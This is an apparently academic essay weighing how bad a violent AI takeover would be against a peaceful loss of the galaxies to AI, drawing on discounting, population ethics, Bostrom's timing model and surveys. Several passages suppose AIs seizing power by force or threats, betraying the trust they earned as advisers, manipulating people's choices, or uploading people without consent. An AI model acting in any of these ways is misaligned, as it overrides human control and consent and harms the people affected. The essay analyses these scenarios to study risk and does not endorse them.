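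The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. Discussing Hutchinson (2026) in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he put the chance of the human species surviving past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity at perhaps 80% or more. He calculated that sustaining all of current civilization takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a small part of that. His estimate covers peaceful disempowerment as well as takeover, so we should expect it to give a better chance of survival than Greenblatt's. It also concerns the species, which could survive even if most people died. Another participant in the discussion, Linch, expected death rates either below 5% or above 95%, even in very violent takeovers, much as Levin does.

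Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die", though he didn't give a probability.

Greenblatt and Levin both think disagreements of this size shouldn't change what most people do about AI. That is reasonable when deciding whether to prevent takeovers, which are terrible on either estimate. But for people alive now, the main difference between a takeover and a peaceful loss is the deaths, about four billion on Greenblatt's estimate and seven billion on Levin's.

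Each person killed in a violent takeover might also lose more than someone who dies today. A thirty-year-old who dies now loses perhaps fifty years. If AIs would otherwise have developed medicine that stopped ageing, she would lose centuries. People who lost the cosmos without violence might well get that medicine. Someone who counts only present people could then prefer a non-violent loss to a future in which humans kept control but developed the medicine too late for people alive now.

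### What people lose when nobody dies

People who survived a violent takeover would lose nearly everything that people lose in a peaceful one, and often their homes and families too. Because most of these losses occur in both cases, counting them affects the comparison between a peaceful takeover and human control more than the comparison between a peaceful takeover and a violent one.

Autonomy is at risk even if the AIs are kind. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought an AI might reasonably decide that it knew better than people what they would want after a month's thought, and upload them without waiting for an answer. The commenter also suspected that aliens who might pay AIs to preserve humanity would respect our choices more as we respect trees than as we respect dogs. People might then have excellent lives that somebody else had designed without considering what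 they would choose.

They would also lose standing. Adults whose rich parents pay for everything may lack nothing, but they have to keep their parents' goodwill and can't make the claims on them that an equal could. Humanity would be in a similar position if it had nothing that AIs needed. Some people wouldn't mind, but others would find it humiliating to live in a civilization where nothing important depended on humans.

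Property would be less secure, because people couldn't defend it if the AIs changed their minds. Even a small annual risk is serious for people who expect to live a very long time. Suppose the chance of AIs ending human property rights were 0.1% a year. Someone with an ordinary lifespan could almost ignore that risk, but the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63%.

The last thing people would lose is a say in what civilization becomes. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that most people have no such say now. A typical worker does a job that somebody else would do just as well, and her purchases have no effect on prices. Her vote almost never decides an election, and if it did, the winner might ignore her. She has no influence on which technologies scientists develop or which ideas become popular, and only moderate influence on what her own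 children believe. Yet people like her are often reasonably happy, and hardly any of them want to control the cosmos. Millidge therefore doubts that they would mind much if AIs took over from the bankers, officials and engineers who make these decisions today.

He thinks people alive now might even gain. AIs that were only moderately aligned could govern better than many governments, and people could live on capital or welfare payments in a much richer world. He compares this with the descendants of aristocrats, who have lost most of their families' political power but are still richer than average and no longer die of smallpox. He estimates that a billionth of the stars would amount to hundreds of galaxies, enough for trillions of people to live in abundance. But he thinks people might get nothing if a single unaligned superintelligence controlled everything, so his optimism depends on there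 being many AIs that cooperate with one another.

Millidge is right that individuals have little influence to lose, but humanity as a whole could still have a lot to lose. Voters often remove governments together, though no single voter can. If everyone lost the vote at once, each person would lose a negligible amount of influence, but the electorate would lose all of its influence, and every voter would lose the protection of living under a government that others can remove. Workers also have this kind of collective leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment depends on such leverage disappearing.

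Even the people who hold power today share many needs and concerns with those who don't. A banker who has never thought about the typical worker still needs clean air and food, grows old and may worry about her children. She therefore has her own reasons to oppose many policies that would be disastrous for everyone else, but an AI could tolerate those policies. Millidge grants that disempowerment is very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity. His argument is strongest as a prediction of how people would feel, and MacAskill agrees with that prediction. He expects people to feel fairly comfortable in most disempowerment scenarios.

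How people feel can't be the only measure of what they lose, though. Greenblatt counts his rewired people as dead, although they would feel wonderful. People who came to accept AI rule because it had treated them well for decades are very different, and many of them might be right to accept it. Anyone using people's contentment as evidence therefore has to know how it came about.

### Whether force is a wrong in itself

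Suppose AIs take over by threatening governments and never have to carry out the threat. Nobody dies, and humans end up with the same wealth and freedom as if the AIs had bought the same resources honestly. Many people would still think the takeover was worse than the purchase. If so, they believe force is bad for some reason beyond the deaths and poverty it causes.

One explanation is that people have a right not to be threatened or robbed, which a thief violates even if he leaves his victims better off. Another is that a coup lacks the consent that sellers give to a sale. The wrong may be worse if the AIs had spent years as advisers and assistants, because they would be betraying people who had trusted them with access to power stations and armies. Greenblatt's example of killing everyone for an extra galaxy suggests that people widely consider some ways of gaining resources unacceptable,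 although he used it to show what motives are possible, not to defend a theory of rights.

Someone who judges only by outcomes could say the bloodless takeover was worse because people felt fear while the threat lasted and lost trust afterwards, or because the threat is a reason to expect worse from these AIs later. Once the example rules out all of these differences, she has to say that the two cases are equally bad, unless she counts a violation of rights as a bad outcome in itself. Some people who judge by outcomes do, but they then have to say how many deaths would be as bad as that violation.

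Even if people have a right not to be killed, that right restricts what others may do, and it isn't obvious that it makes a murder a worse event than a fatal accident for someone deciding which to prevent. It is also unclear whether an AI can wrong anyone. If AIs aren't moral agents, a takeover would be more like an earthquake than a crime, and the developers who exposed the victims to the risk without asking them would be the ones who had wronged them.

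Those developers might wrong people in a non-violent loss too. If a few companies and governments handed the cosmos to AIs, they would be giving away something most of humanity had never agreed to give up. Consent can be doubtful even when everyone gives it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined AIs manoeuvring people into a choice between death, a modest life in the body and a far richer life as an upload. Most people would choose to be uploads, but the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best. The AIs use no force at the moment of choice, but people still have reason to complain about how the AIs narrowed their options.

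The wrong of using force therefore counts against a violent takeover, but losing the cosmos without violence also involves some wrongs. For the wrong of force to matter as much as the deaths Greenblatt estimates, a person would have to think that a bloodless takeover is worse than an honest purchase, and that the difference is as bad as four billion deaths.

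## Choosing how much the long-run future weighs

Four billion deaths could decide the comparison or hardly affect it, depending on how much a person cares about the distant future that humans lose in both outcomes. The long-run weight, f, expresses how much they care. Nobody can measure f, because it describes a person's values, but people give reasons for setting it high or low. Their positions range from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly 0.

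Judging how bad an outcome would be is different from deciding what to do about it. A famine a thousand years ago was terrible, even though nobody can prevent it now. Some well-known objections to caring about the long run concern only what we can predict or influence. They may be good reasons to spend money on other problems, but they don't show that losing the galaxies would matter less.

### The case for a weight near 1

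In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Bostrom concluded that every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of about a hundred trillion potential lives. The number would be larger if minds ran on computers. He assumed that one star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster.

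Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of losing everything matters more than settling space quickly, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth more than avoiding that delay.

The eight billion people alive today are less than a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ who could live at one time in a settled supercluster. Someone who counts all lives equally and adds them up therefore has an f above 0.9999999999999. To get Greenblatt's 0.95, she would have to count each person alive today several hundred billion times as much as each of those future people.

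The argument for counting future people equally is that a child's pain is no less bad because she lives in another country, and it is hard to see why living in another millennium should make it less bad. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill combine this premise with the expected size of the future to argue for strong longtermism, the thesis that in a wide class of decisions, the best options are among the few with the best expected effects on the very long run. If they are right, we could often ignore nearer effects when choosing.

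Many people reject the premise because of what it implies. If present people count for a ten-trillionth of the total, then killing all of them would be almost irrelevant in itself, and one LessWrong commenter refused to take seriously any moral framework with that result. A defender can answer that each present person matters as much as any future person, and that the future outweighs them only because it is so large. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that the worst massacre in history could have a negligible effect on the total.

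Another objection is that strong longtermism leads to fanaticism, the pursuit of tiny chances of enormous value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligence for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A charity that could save a life for $5,000 would almost certainly save 200,000 people with the same money. Even if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, spending the money on alignment would save only 80,000 of them in expectation. But if 10²³ people would live later were the catastrophe prevented, the expected gain is 10¹⁸ lives.

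Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections, but reply that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences too. Suppose someone can repeatedly accept a very slightly lower chance of winning for a vastly larger prize. Each trade looks sensible, but enough of them leave her with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, she has to refuse one of the trades, however large the prize it offers. In any case, fanaticism is an objection to certain gambles. Someone comparing two futures in which AIs definitely have the galaxies isn't gambling, so she can reject fanaticism and still have an f near 1.

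### Doubts about predicting and influencing the future

We might not know whether anything we do makes the distant future better or worse. The Global Priorities Institute lists five versions of this worry that Greaves and MacAskill discuss. Unknown effects might be as likely to help as to harm. We might know that there are possibilities we haven't thought of. Any probabilities we choose might be arbitrary. We might be able to give only wide ranges of probabilities. People may reasonably prefer bets with known odds. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that none of these defeats their argument.

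The case for strong longtermism relies partly on attractor states, which are conditions that tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them, extinction being the obvious example. If we can make a bad attractor state less likely this century, we don't need to predict the details of the next million years. *A critical analysis of the case for strong longtermism* objects that this argument works only if there are persistent states other than extinction, and questions whether there are. It also doubts that expected-value models are reliable over such long periods.

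AI control of distant galaxies would be a persistent state, but earlier losses of control might not be, because people could win back a parliament or a company. The objection therefore applies better to the early stages of a peaceful loss than to its final stage.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermist's way of adding up value but disputes the size of the total. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who are very worried about extinction should expect the future to be short. Suppose civilization has a 20% chance of ending in each century, and every century it survives is equally valuable. The expected number of further centuries is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, or 4. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to 5. Removing the risk for one century adds only one century's worth of value, however high the risk is.

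If the present century counts as 1 and the expected future as 4, the long-run weight is at most 0.8. Most of the centuries in that future would probably pass before anyone settled another galaxy, so the share of the weight that depends on the cosmic endowment would be much smaller.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", and that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity has safer technology and many separate settlements. An astronomically large future requires something like this, because even a constant risk of 0.1% per century leaves an expected future of only about a thousand centuries. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall. Distance would protect settlements from wars and asteroid strikes elsewhere, but might not protect them from a dangerous technology that they all had.

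His argument implies that people lose less to AIs, because it lowers the expected value of a human-controlled future. If people would probably have destroyed themselves before leaving the solar system, AIs that take the other galaxies deprive them of little. The argument doesn't show that the galaxies would have been worth little if people had reached them.

*A case against strong longtermism* proposes a different way to avoid relying on uncertain totals, which is to build support for preventing existential risks among people with many different values, without speculating about how large the future could be. This works well for violent takeover, which nearly everyone has reason to fear, but less well for a non-violent loss, because people who don't care about distant galaxies may see little reason to prevent it.

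### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay divides the weight by 1.01. A century of delay divides it by about 2.7, and a million years divides it by about 10⁴³²¹.

No plausible number of future people could make up for this. Longtermists have estimated that the reachable universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ people, living as software on huge computers. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ship would take at least that many years to get there. By then, a rate of 1% a year would have divided the value of every life there by about 10¹⁰⁸⁰⁰, and even a rate of 0.1% would have divided it by about 10¹⁰⁸⁵. Anyone who applies a constant rate of this kind therefore has an f of practically zero for other galaxies, and would count losing them peacefully as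 almost no loss.

There are two reasons for discounting, and they justify different rates. Pure time preference means caring less about something just because it happens later. People are often impatient in this way about their own lives, and a government might reasonably reflect that. Without some discounting, each generation might also have to live in poverty to make later, more numerous generations slightly better off.

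But applying pure time preference to other people's lives has strange results. A Roman official in Cleopatra's day who discounted at 1% a year would have judged one death in his own time to be worse than 700 million deaths today. The economist Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of how much a society should save, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments in this way was ethically indefensible. People who feel closer to their own generation can favour it directly, without a rule that also favours someone born in the year 500,000 over someone born in the year 600,000.

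Discounting for uncertainty is easier to defend. If there is a 1% chance each year that something will cancel the effects of what we do now, later effects should count for less. The chance that the effects last a million years would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵. But this assumes the risk stays at 1%, and we have little reason to be sure it will never fall.

Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk stays at 1% forever, and a 10% chance that the situation soon becomes permanent. The effects then have about a 10% chance of lasting a million years, and almost the same chance of lasting a billion. The economist Martin Weitzman made the general point in 1998 that when we are unsure which rate is right, the lowest possible rate increasingly determines the average as we look further ahead.

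In an exchange with Matthew Barnett, Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion. He imagined something as bad as the torture of 10³⁰ people a million years from now, and was fairly confident that he could change its probability by more than one in ten billion. That is an expected difference of more than 10²⁰ people, which a 1% yearly discount rate would reduce to almost nothing. He guessed that uncertainty justified a moderate fixed discount instead, leaving perhaps 10% or 1% of the value. The same discount would apply to everything in the very long run, so it would rarely change his decisions.

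Barnett thought Greenblatt was neglecting the argument that uncertainty justifies a high discount rate. He has explained elsewhere why someone who cares about the long run might still concentrate on the near future. If the effects of our actions mostly fade over time, helping people now may be the best way we have to help people later, or the present may be the only period we can predictably improve.

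Barnett is probably right about most of what people do, since a tax reform or a new school will have no predictable effect in a million years. But control of the galaxies is unusually likely to last, so Greenblatt's fixed reduction seems more suitable there. Both men are also discussing what we can influence, and the torture of 10³⁰ people would be just as bad if we couldn't influence it.

Barnett also has a reason other than discounting for favouring the near future. He roughly estimated that aligned AI built in a hundred years would be worth half as much to him as aligned AI built tomorrow, which is equivalent to discounting at about 0.7% a year for a century. He explained that he values the people who exist now, along with their communities, relationships and values, and that much of this will be gone by then. He also values good experiences in any sentient being, so the distant future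 still matters to him.

### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who exist already or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. This fits how most of us think about having children. A couple who would have had a happy child but decide against it haven't wronged anyone, and nobody is sad for the child who never existed. Likewise, if AIs take a galaxy and leave it empty, nobody has been deprived of a life there.

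After a few generations, a world run by AIs would have few people in common with a world run by humans, because small changes in when parents meet and conceive change who is born. On a strict person-affecting view, the later people in the AI-run world can't complain that human control would have been better for them, because under human control they would never have been born.

Greenblatt finds such views very implausible because they are indifferent to the torture of any number of people whom our choices bring into existence. A defender can adopt an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. The distant future then matters a great deal, but only because of the suffering it might contain. Someone with this view could have an f near 1 and still prefer that AIs fill the galaxies with lifeless machinery if humans would have filled them with both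 joy and misery.

A person-affecting view doesn't guarantee a low f even without the asymmetry. Greenblatt points out that if more happiness for existing people is always proportionally better, we should use most of the universe's resources to run huge numbers of happy copies of them. Hardly anyone wants this, which suggests to him that such views really differ from his own because they involve diminishing returns to resources.

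### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if we count only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die of something and about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases average life expectancy when

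(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI, but about 2.5% of people die in that time. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

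Discounting at 3% a year reduces the value of the centuries people might gain. At that rate, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of 11.3 years for the 50% case. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. With a large enough improvement in quality, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because waiting delays the better life.

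These figures are about extinction, but Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He therefore thinks the highest tolerable chance of misalignment is "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions. For example, if half of people died in a takeover, as Greenblatt estimates, and the survivors received the new medicine, average life expectancy would be 0.5 × 1,400, or 700 years, still far above 40. If the AIs gave the survivors no medicine, it would fall to 20 years.

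On the same assumptions, a non-violent loss in which everyone receives the medicine gives existing people 1,400 years, the same as human control with that medicine. They therefore lose no years of life in the peaceful outcome and half of those years in the violent one. When f is near zero, the claim that the two outcomes are "about as bad" is clearly false.

Average life expectancy can rise, however, even when most people lose. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that a deal that killed 97% of people and extended the lives of the other 3% would also pass Bostrom's simplest test, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Bostrom answered that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he added more complicated models because it omits matters such as how the gains are distributed. In those models, the old, the sick and the poor favor an early launch more than the young and comfortable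 do, and averaging can't resolve that conflict.

Another critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary research is to find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that such a breakthrough could justify much longer delays. If people expected one within twenty years, they would have much less reason to accept a large risk now.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious. He favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, and he denies that his analysis supports any particular policy by itself. He has also written that he wouldn't endorse the purely person-affecting stance, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

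### Keeping humanity going for its own sake

Many people want humanity to continue without wanting to maximise the number of happy lives. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and considers it speciesist, because it discriminates by species and rules out in principle that an AI civilization could be equally valuable.

He also thinks the view demands too much of present people. Someone who holds it might delay a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. At today's death rate, about six billion people would die during the delay, including people not yet born. If we count all deaths equally, the delay makes sense only for someone who values humanity's survival about 75 times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

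The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains this concern without assuming that humans are superior. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Many people would then see little point in researching cancer, writing novels or improving institutions. Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. He also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. A person can want human life to continue without denying that AIs matter, just as a Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without claiming that Spanish speakers matter less.

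In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives us a reason to ensure that it survives. It doesn't follow that we should create as many people as possible, just as someone who values tigers as a species needn't want as many tigers as possible.

These replies answer the charge of speciesism better than the charge that the view demands too much, since neither philosopher says how many present lives a small increase in humanity's chances is worth. Barnett can also object that much of what people want to preserve will disappear anyway, because he expects our culture and moral values to change dramatically even if the species survives. But a language can survive centuries of change, and people who love it can welcome changes its speakers make while opposing its replacement by another language.

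Wanting humanity to continue is a concern about the very long run, but humanity needs almost none of the cosmic endowment to survive. Humanity would therefore survive a lasting non-violent loss, but on Greenblatt's estimate it would have a 25% chance of extinction in a violent takeover. Someone who gave 60 of her 100 points to human survival would lose none of them in the non-violent loss and an expected 15 in the violent takeover.

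Scheffler's reasons may be harder to satisfy than this. If AIs did all the science and made all the important decisions, people would still exist, but some of the activities they wanted to pass on might become hobbies. Someone who cares about humanity making its own history would lose much of what she values even if the population grew.

### Views of extinction when nobody dies

The philosopher Émile P. Torres divides views of human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, into three groups. Torres separates the process of going extinct, which may involve great suffering, from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think that this absence would be better than humanity continuing to exist, though most of them strongly oppose killing anyone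 to achieve it.

Torres gives the example of an AI that persuades everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children. Humanity dies out over about 120 years, and nobody's life ends early. This example separates the three groups more clearly than a massacre does, because nearly everyone condemns a massacre. The groups' views are about extinction, so they don't cover a future in which humans survive, but the reasons behind each view still apply to it.

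| View | AIs kill everyone | Humanity freely dies out | Humans live on while AIs hold the galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad | Bad only if people suffer or die early |
| Further-loss | Terrible, with the lost future on top | Very bad | From minor to nearly as bad as extinction, depending on which loss matters |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but better afterwards | An improvement | Worse than dying out peacefully, because human life continues |

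People with further-loss views disagree most about the last case. Those who regret the happy lives that would never exist would think it almost as bad for humans to keep one planet as to keep none, unless AIs create good lives in their place. Those who regret the end of art, friendship and the memory of past people would see little loss, because all of these could continue on Earth. Others regret that humanity would leave its work unfinished, such as a scientific theory of the universe. They might not mind if AIs finished it, or they might mind very much that people hadn't.

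Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, stresses that violent extinction is still a grave matter on this view. We can't fully imagine eight billion deaths, and people who knew that everyone was about to die would lose the comfort that life would go on without them. An equivalence theorist can therefore consider violent takeover the worst possible event and see little wrong with a peaceful loss of the galaxies.

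### What people say they value

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how ordinary people think about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked 2,507 British and American members of the public and British students to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone with a high f should choose the second and third, because only extinction removes the whole future.

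In the basic version, only about 23% did. The share rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. It reached about 77% when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate deaths unless something directs their attention to what comes later.

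These answers suggest that many people would at first call a violent takeover far worse than a peaceful loss, but that some would change their minds after thinking about what humanity might have done with the galaxies. The answers therefore don't reveal a fixed f. It is unclear which answer better represents people's values, because the longer description might correct an oversight or might lead them to agree with a conclusion they wouldn't otherwise accept.

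In 2022, Caviola and colleagues published nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, which counts against Narveson's view as a description of common opinion. They also thought a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so they gave suffering more weight than happiness.

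In newer research, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023 about AIs that might have minds of their own. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on creating it and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Many people seem willing to give such AIs some moral weight but would prefer that nobody build them. None of these questions covered whether people would mind AIs inheriting the galaxies if humans stayed safe and rich, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would think of a non-violent loss.

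If someone finds several of these positions plausible, how she combines them can matter more than how plausible she finds each one. Suppose she gives even odds to a view that adds up all future lives and to one that counts only people alive now. If she assigns each view half of her 100 points, her f is about 0.5. If she instead measures both in numbers of lives, the future is so much larger that her f would stay close to 1 even if she gave the first view a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Bostrom has suggested treating the person-affecting view as one group in a "moral parliament", where delegates for different moral views bargain over decisions, so that the view with the largest numbers doesn't win automatically. A person can then reach an intermediate f without believing any single moral theory supports it.

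## Choosing how value grows with resources

Two people can each give 95 of their 100 points to the long run and still disagree about how bad it would be to lose the galaxies. One wants the universe to contain as many flourishing lives as it can support. The other cares about people a million years from now as much as people today, but she thinks that a hundred billion of them living happily around one star would be close to the best possible future. If AIs peacefully took all the other stars, the first person would lose almost everything she hoped for, while the second would lose very little.

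### Three value functions

A value function gives the value V of any quantity of resources R, assuming that people use each part of it equally well. On the linear function,

V(R) = R,

twice the resources are twice as good. On the logarithmic function,

V(R) = log(1 + R/H),

each extra unit adds less than the one before, and H is the scale at which this starts to matter. Once R is much larger than H, every doubling adds about the same amount, so going from one star to two is worth as much as going from a billion galaxies to two billion. The logarithmic function still has no ceiling, whereas a bounded function approaches a maximum that no quantity of resources can exceed. A simple bounded function is

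V(R) = R/(R + K),

where K is the quantity that gives half the maximum. Satiable values correspond to a bounded function with a small K.

An illustration with round figures (not a published estimate) shows how much these functions differ. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent from Earth today could never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away, so we can affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2005) estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If all were like the Sun, they would together emit 7.6 × 10⁴⁷ watts.

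Suppose H is humanity's present power use and K is a hundred times that, which should be plenty for life on Earth. If AIs add no value with their share, the retained value, v, is the value of what humans keep divided by the value of all the stars.

| What humans keep | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power they use now | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.9% | 1% |
| The Sun | 5 × 10⁻²² | 38% | Nearly 100% |
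| A galaxy of a hundred billion stars | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% of the stars | 0.01% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Half the stars | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The logarithmic column is easier to understand as a count of doublings. Humanity's power use would have to double about 115 times to equal the output of every reachable star, and the first 44 doublings would reach the output of the Sun. Losing 99.99% of the stars removes only about 13 doublings. On Greenblatt's weights, a peaceful outcome that left humans with 0.01% of the stars would then lose 11 points instead of 95. The exact number of stars hardly matters, since using 10²², as the research organisation Forethought does, changes the logarithmic figures for the Sun and for 0.01% of the stars by less than one percentage point.

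The choice of H matters much more. Someone might think returns start to diminish only after humanity has a whole solar system. If H is the Sun's output, keeping the Sun retains 1.4% of the value instead of 38%, while keeping 0.01% of the stars still retains 81%. People with logarithmic values therefore have a fairly robust reason not to worry much about the future Matthew Barnett described, but they may have less reason for reassurance if humans keep only one star.

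A bounded function is reassuring only if it levels off early. If K were the output of all the reachable stars, keeping 0.01% of them would retain about 0.02% of the value, hardly more than the 0.01% retained under the linear function.

Many people probably have values of more than one kind. Greenblatt, for example, wants everyone to be able to live as long as they like and wants some resources used to keep human civilization going. He thought a trillionth of the total would easily be enough, which is about two billion stars in this example. But he hoped most of the rest would go to something better than running literal humans, such as beings with far better experiences than ours. If someone split their long-run points evenly between a satiable part and a linear part, keeping the Sun would save about half of them.

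### Whether the dispute is really about diminishing returns

Greenblatt's argument that person-affecting views really involve diminishing returns relies on hardly anyone wanting to fill the universe with happy copies of existing people. With 2 × 10²¹ stars and eight billion people, each person's copies could have 250 billion stars. Anyone who wanted this would be as upset about losing the galaxies as a utilitarian who wanted to fill them with new people.

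One weakness in this argument is that a copy of someone may be a new person. If so, making copies doesn't benefit the original, and a person-affecting view gives no reason to make them, however its value grows with resources. Even someone who accepts copies as himself may not want more of them. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, the author supposes that he is constantly splitting into many future selves. He doesn't care about having more of them, but he wants as large a proportion of them as possible to be happy. This attitude fits Greenblatt's diagnosis quite well, because a proportion can't rise above 100% however many stars there are.

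We can avoid the puzzle about copies by considering one person's lifespan. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that someone could coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. Such a person would be indifferent between a guaranteed 1,000 years and a coin flip between 2,000 years and immediate death. Many people would surely take the guarantee, and many would still take it if the coin flip offered 10,000 years. If so, they have diminishing returns to extra years of life even without copies, and Greenblatt is probably right about why they don't mind losing the galaxies.

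But the distinction between person-affecting and other views still matters if humanity dies out. If two people have satiable values but only one has a person-affecting view, both would see little loss if humans kept only one solar system. They would disagree about how much worse extinction makes a violent takeover.

### Which values make a near-best future easy to reach

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that surviving, becoming rich and letting people live as they choose would be enough for humanity to reach a wonderful future. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, a future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and use gambles to assign values to the futures in between. A future has a value of 0.5 if a guarantee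 of it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

Their test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives in the solar system, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They call a moral view easygoing if it rates a wide range of futures like this as mostly great, and fussy if it doesn't. A fussy view might object that the society is too small, that people own digital minds, or that people have chosen simple bliss over knowledge and friendship. Those living there might not notice anything wrong.

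If a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, a single flaw could greatly reduce it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48. Most futures in this model fall far short of the best, but the model assumes that no one is trying to improve the weak factors and that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another.

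On linear views, the value of the future depends heavily on how many galaxies people use and how well they use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value if the rest went to waste. The best experiences may also be many times better than ordinary good ones, in which case a universe full of merely pleasant lives would waste most of its potential.

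Whether a bounded view is easygoing depends on what the bound applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, humans can add only a tiny amount to the total. A curved function is almost straight over such a small range, so the view behaves like a linear one. To be easygoing, the view has to bound the difference that humanity makes instead.

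Even then, a lot depends on how the view combines good and bad. It can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the bounded function, or apply the function to each and then subtract. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 of good and none of bad. With the bounded function above and K = 3, subtracting before applying the function gives the first future a value of V(9) = 0.75, which is higher than the second's V(5) = 0.63. Subtracting afterward gives the first future only V(10) − V(1) = 0.52, so the second is better.

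The second method makes small amounts of suffering extremely important in a large universe. If one happy solar system gets us halfway to the maximum good, and the function treats good and bad alike, one solar system of suffering gets us halfway to the maximum bad. Suffering around one star in 10²² could then prevent a mostly great future, however good life was around the others. Someone with this view could be satisfied with what humans do around the Sun and still care enormously about what AIs do elsewhere, so satiable values about good things aren't enough to make a peaceful loss harmless.

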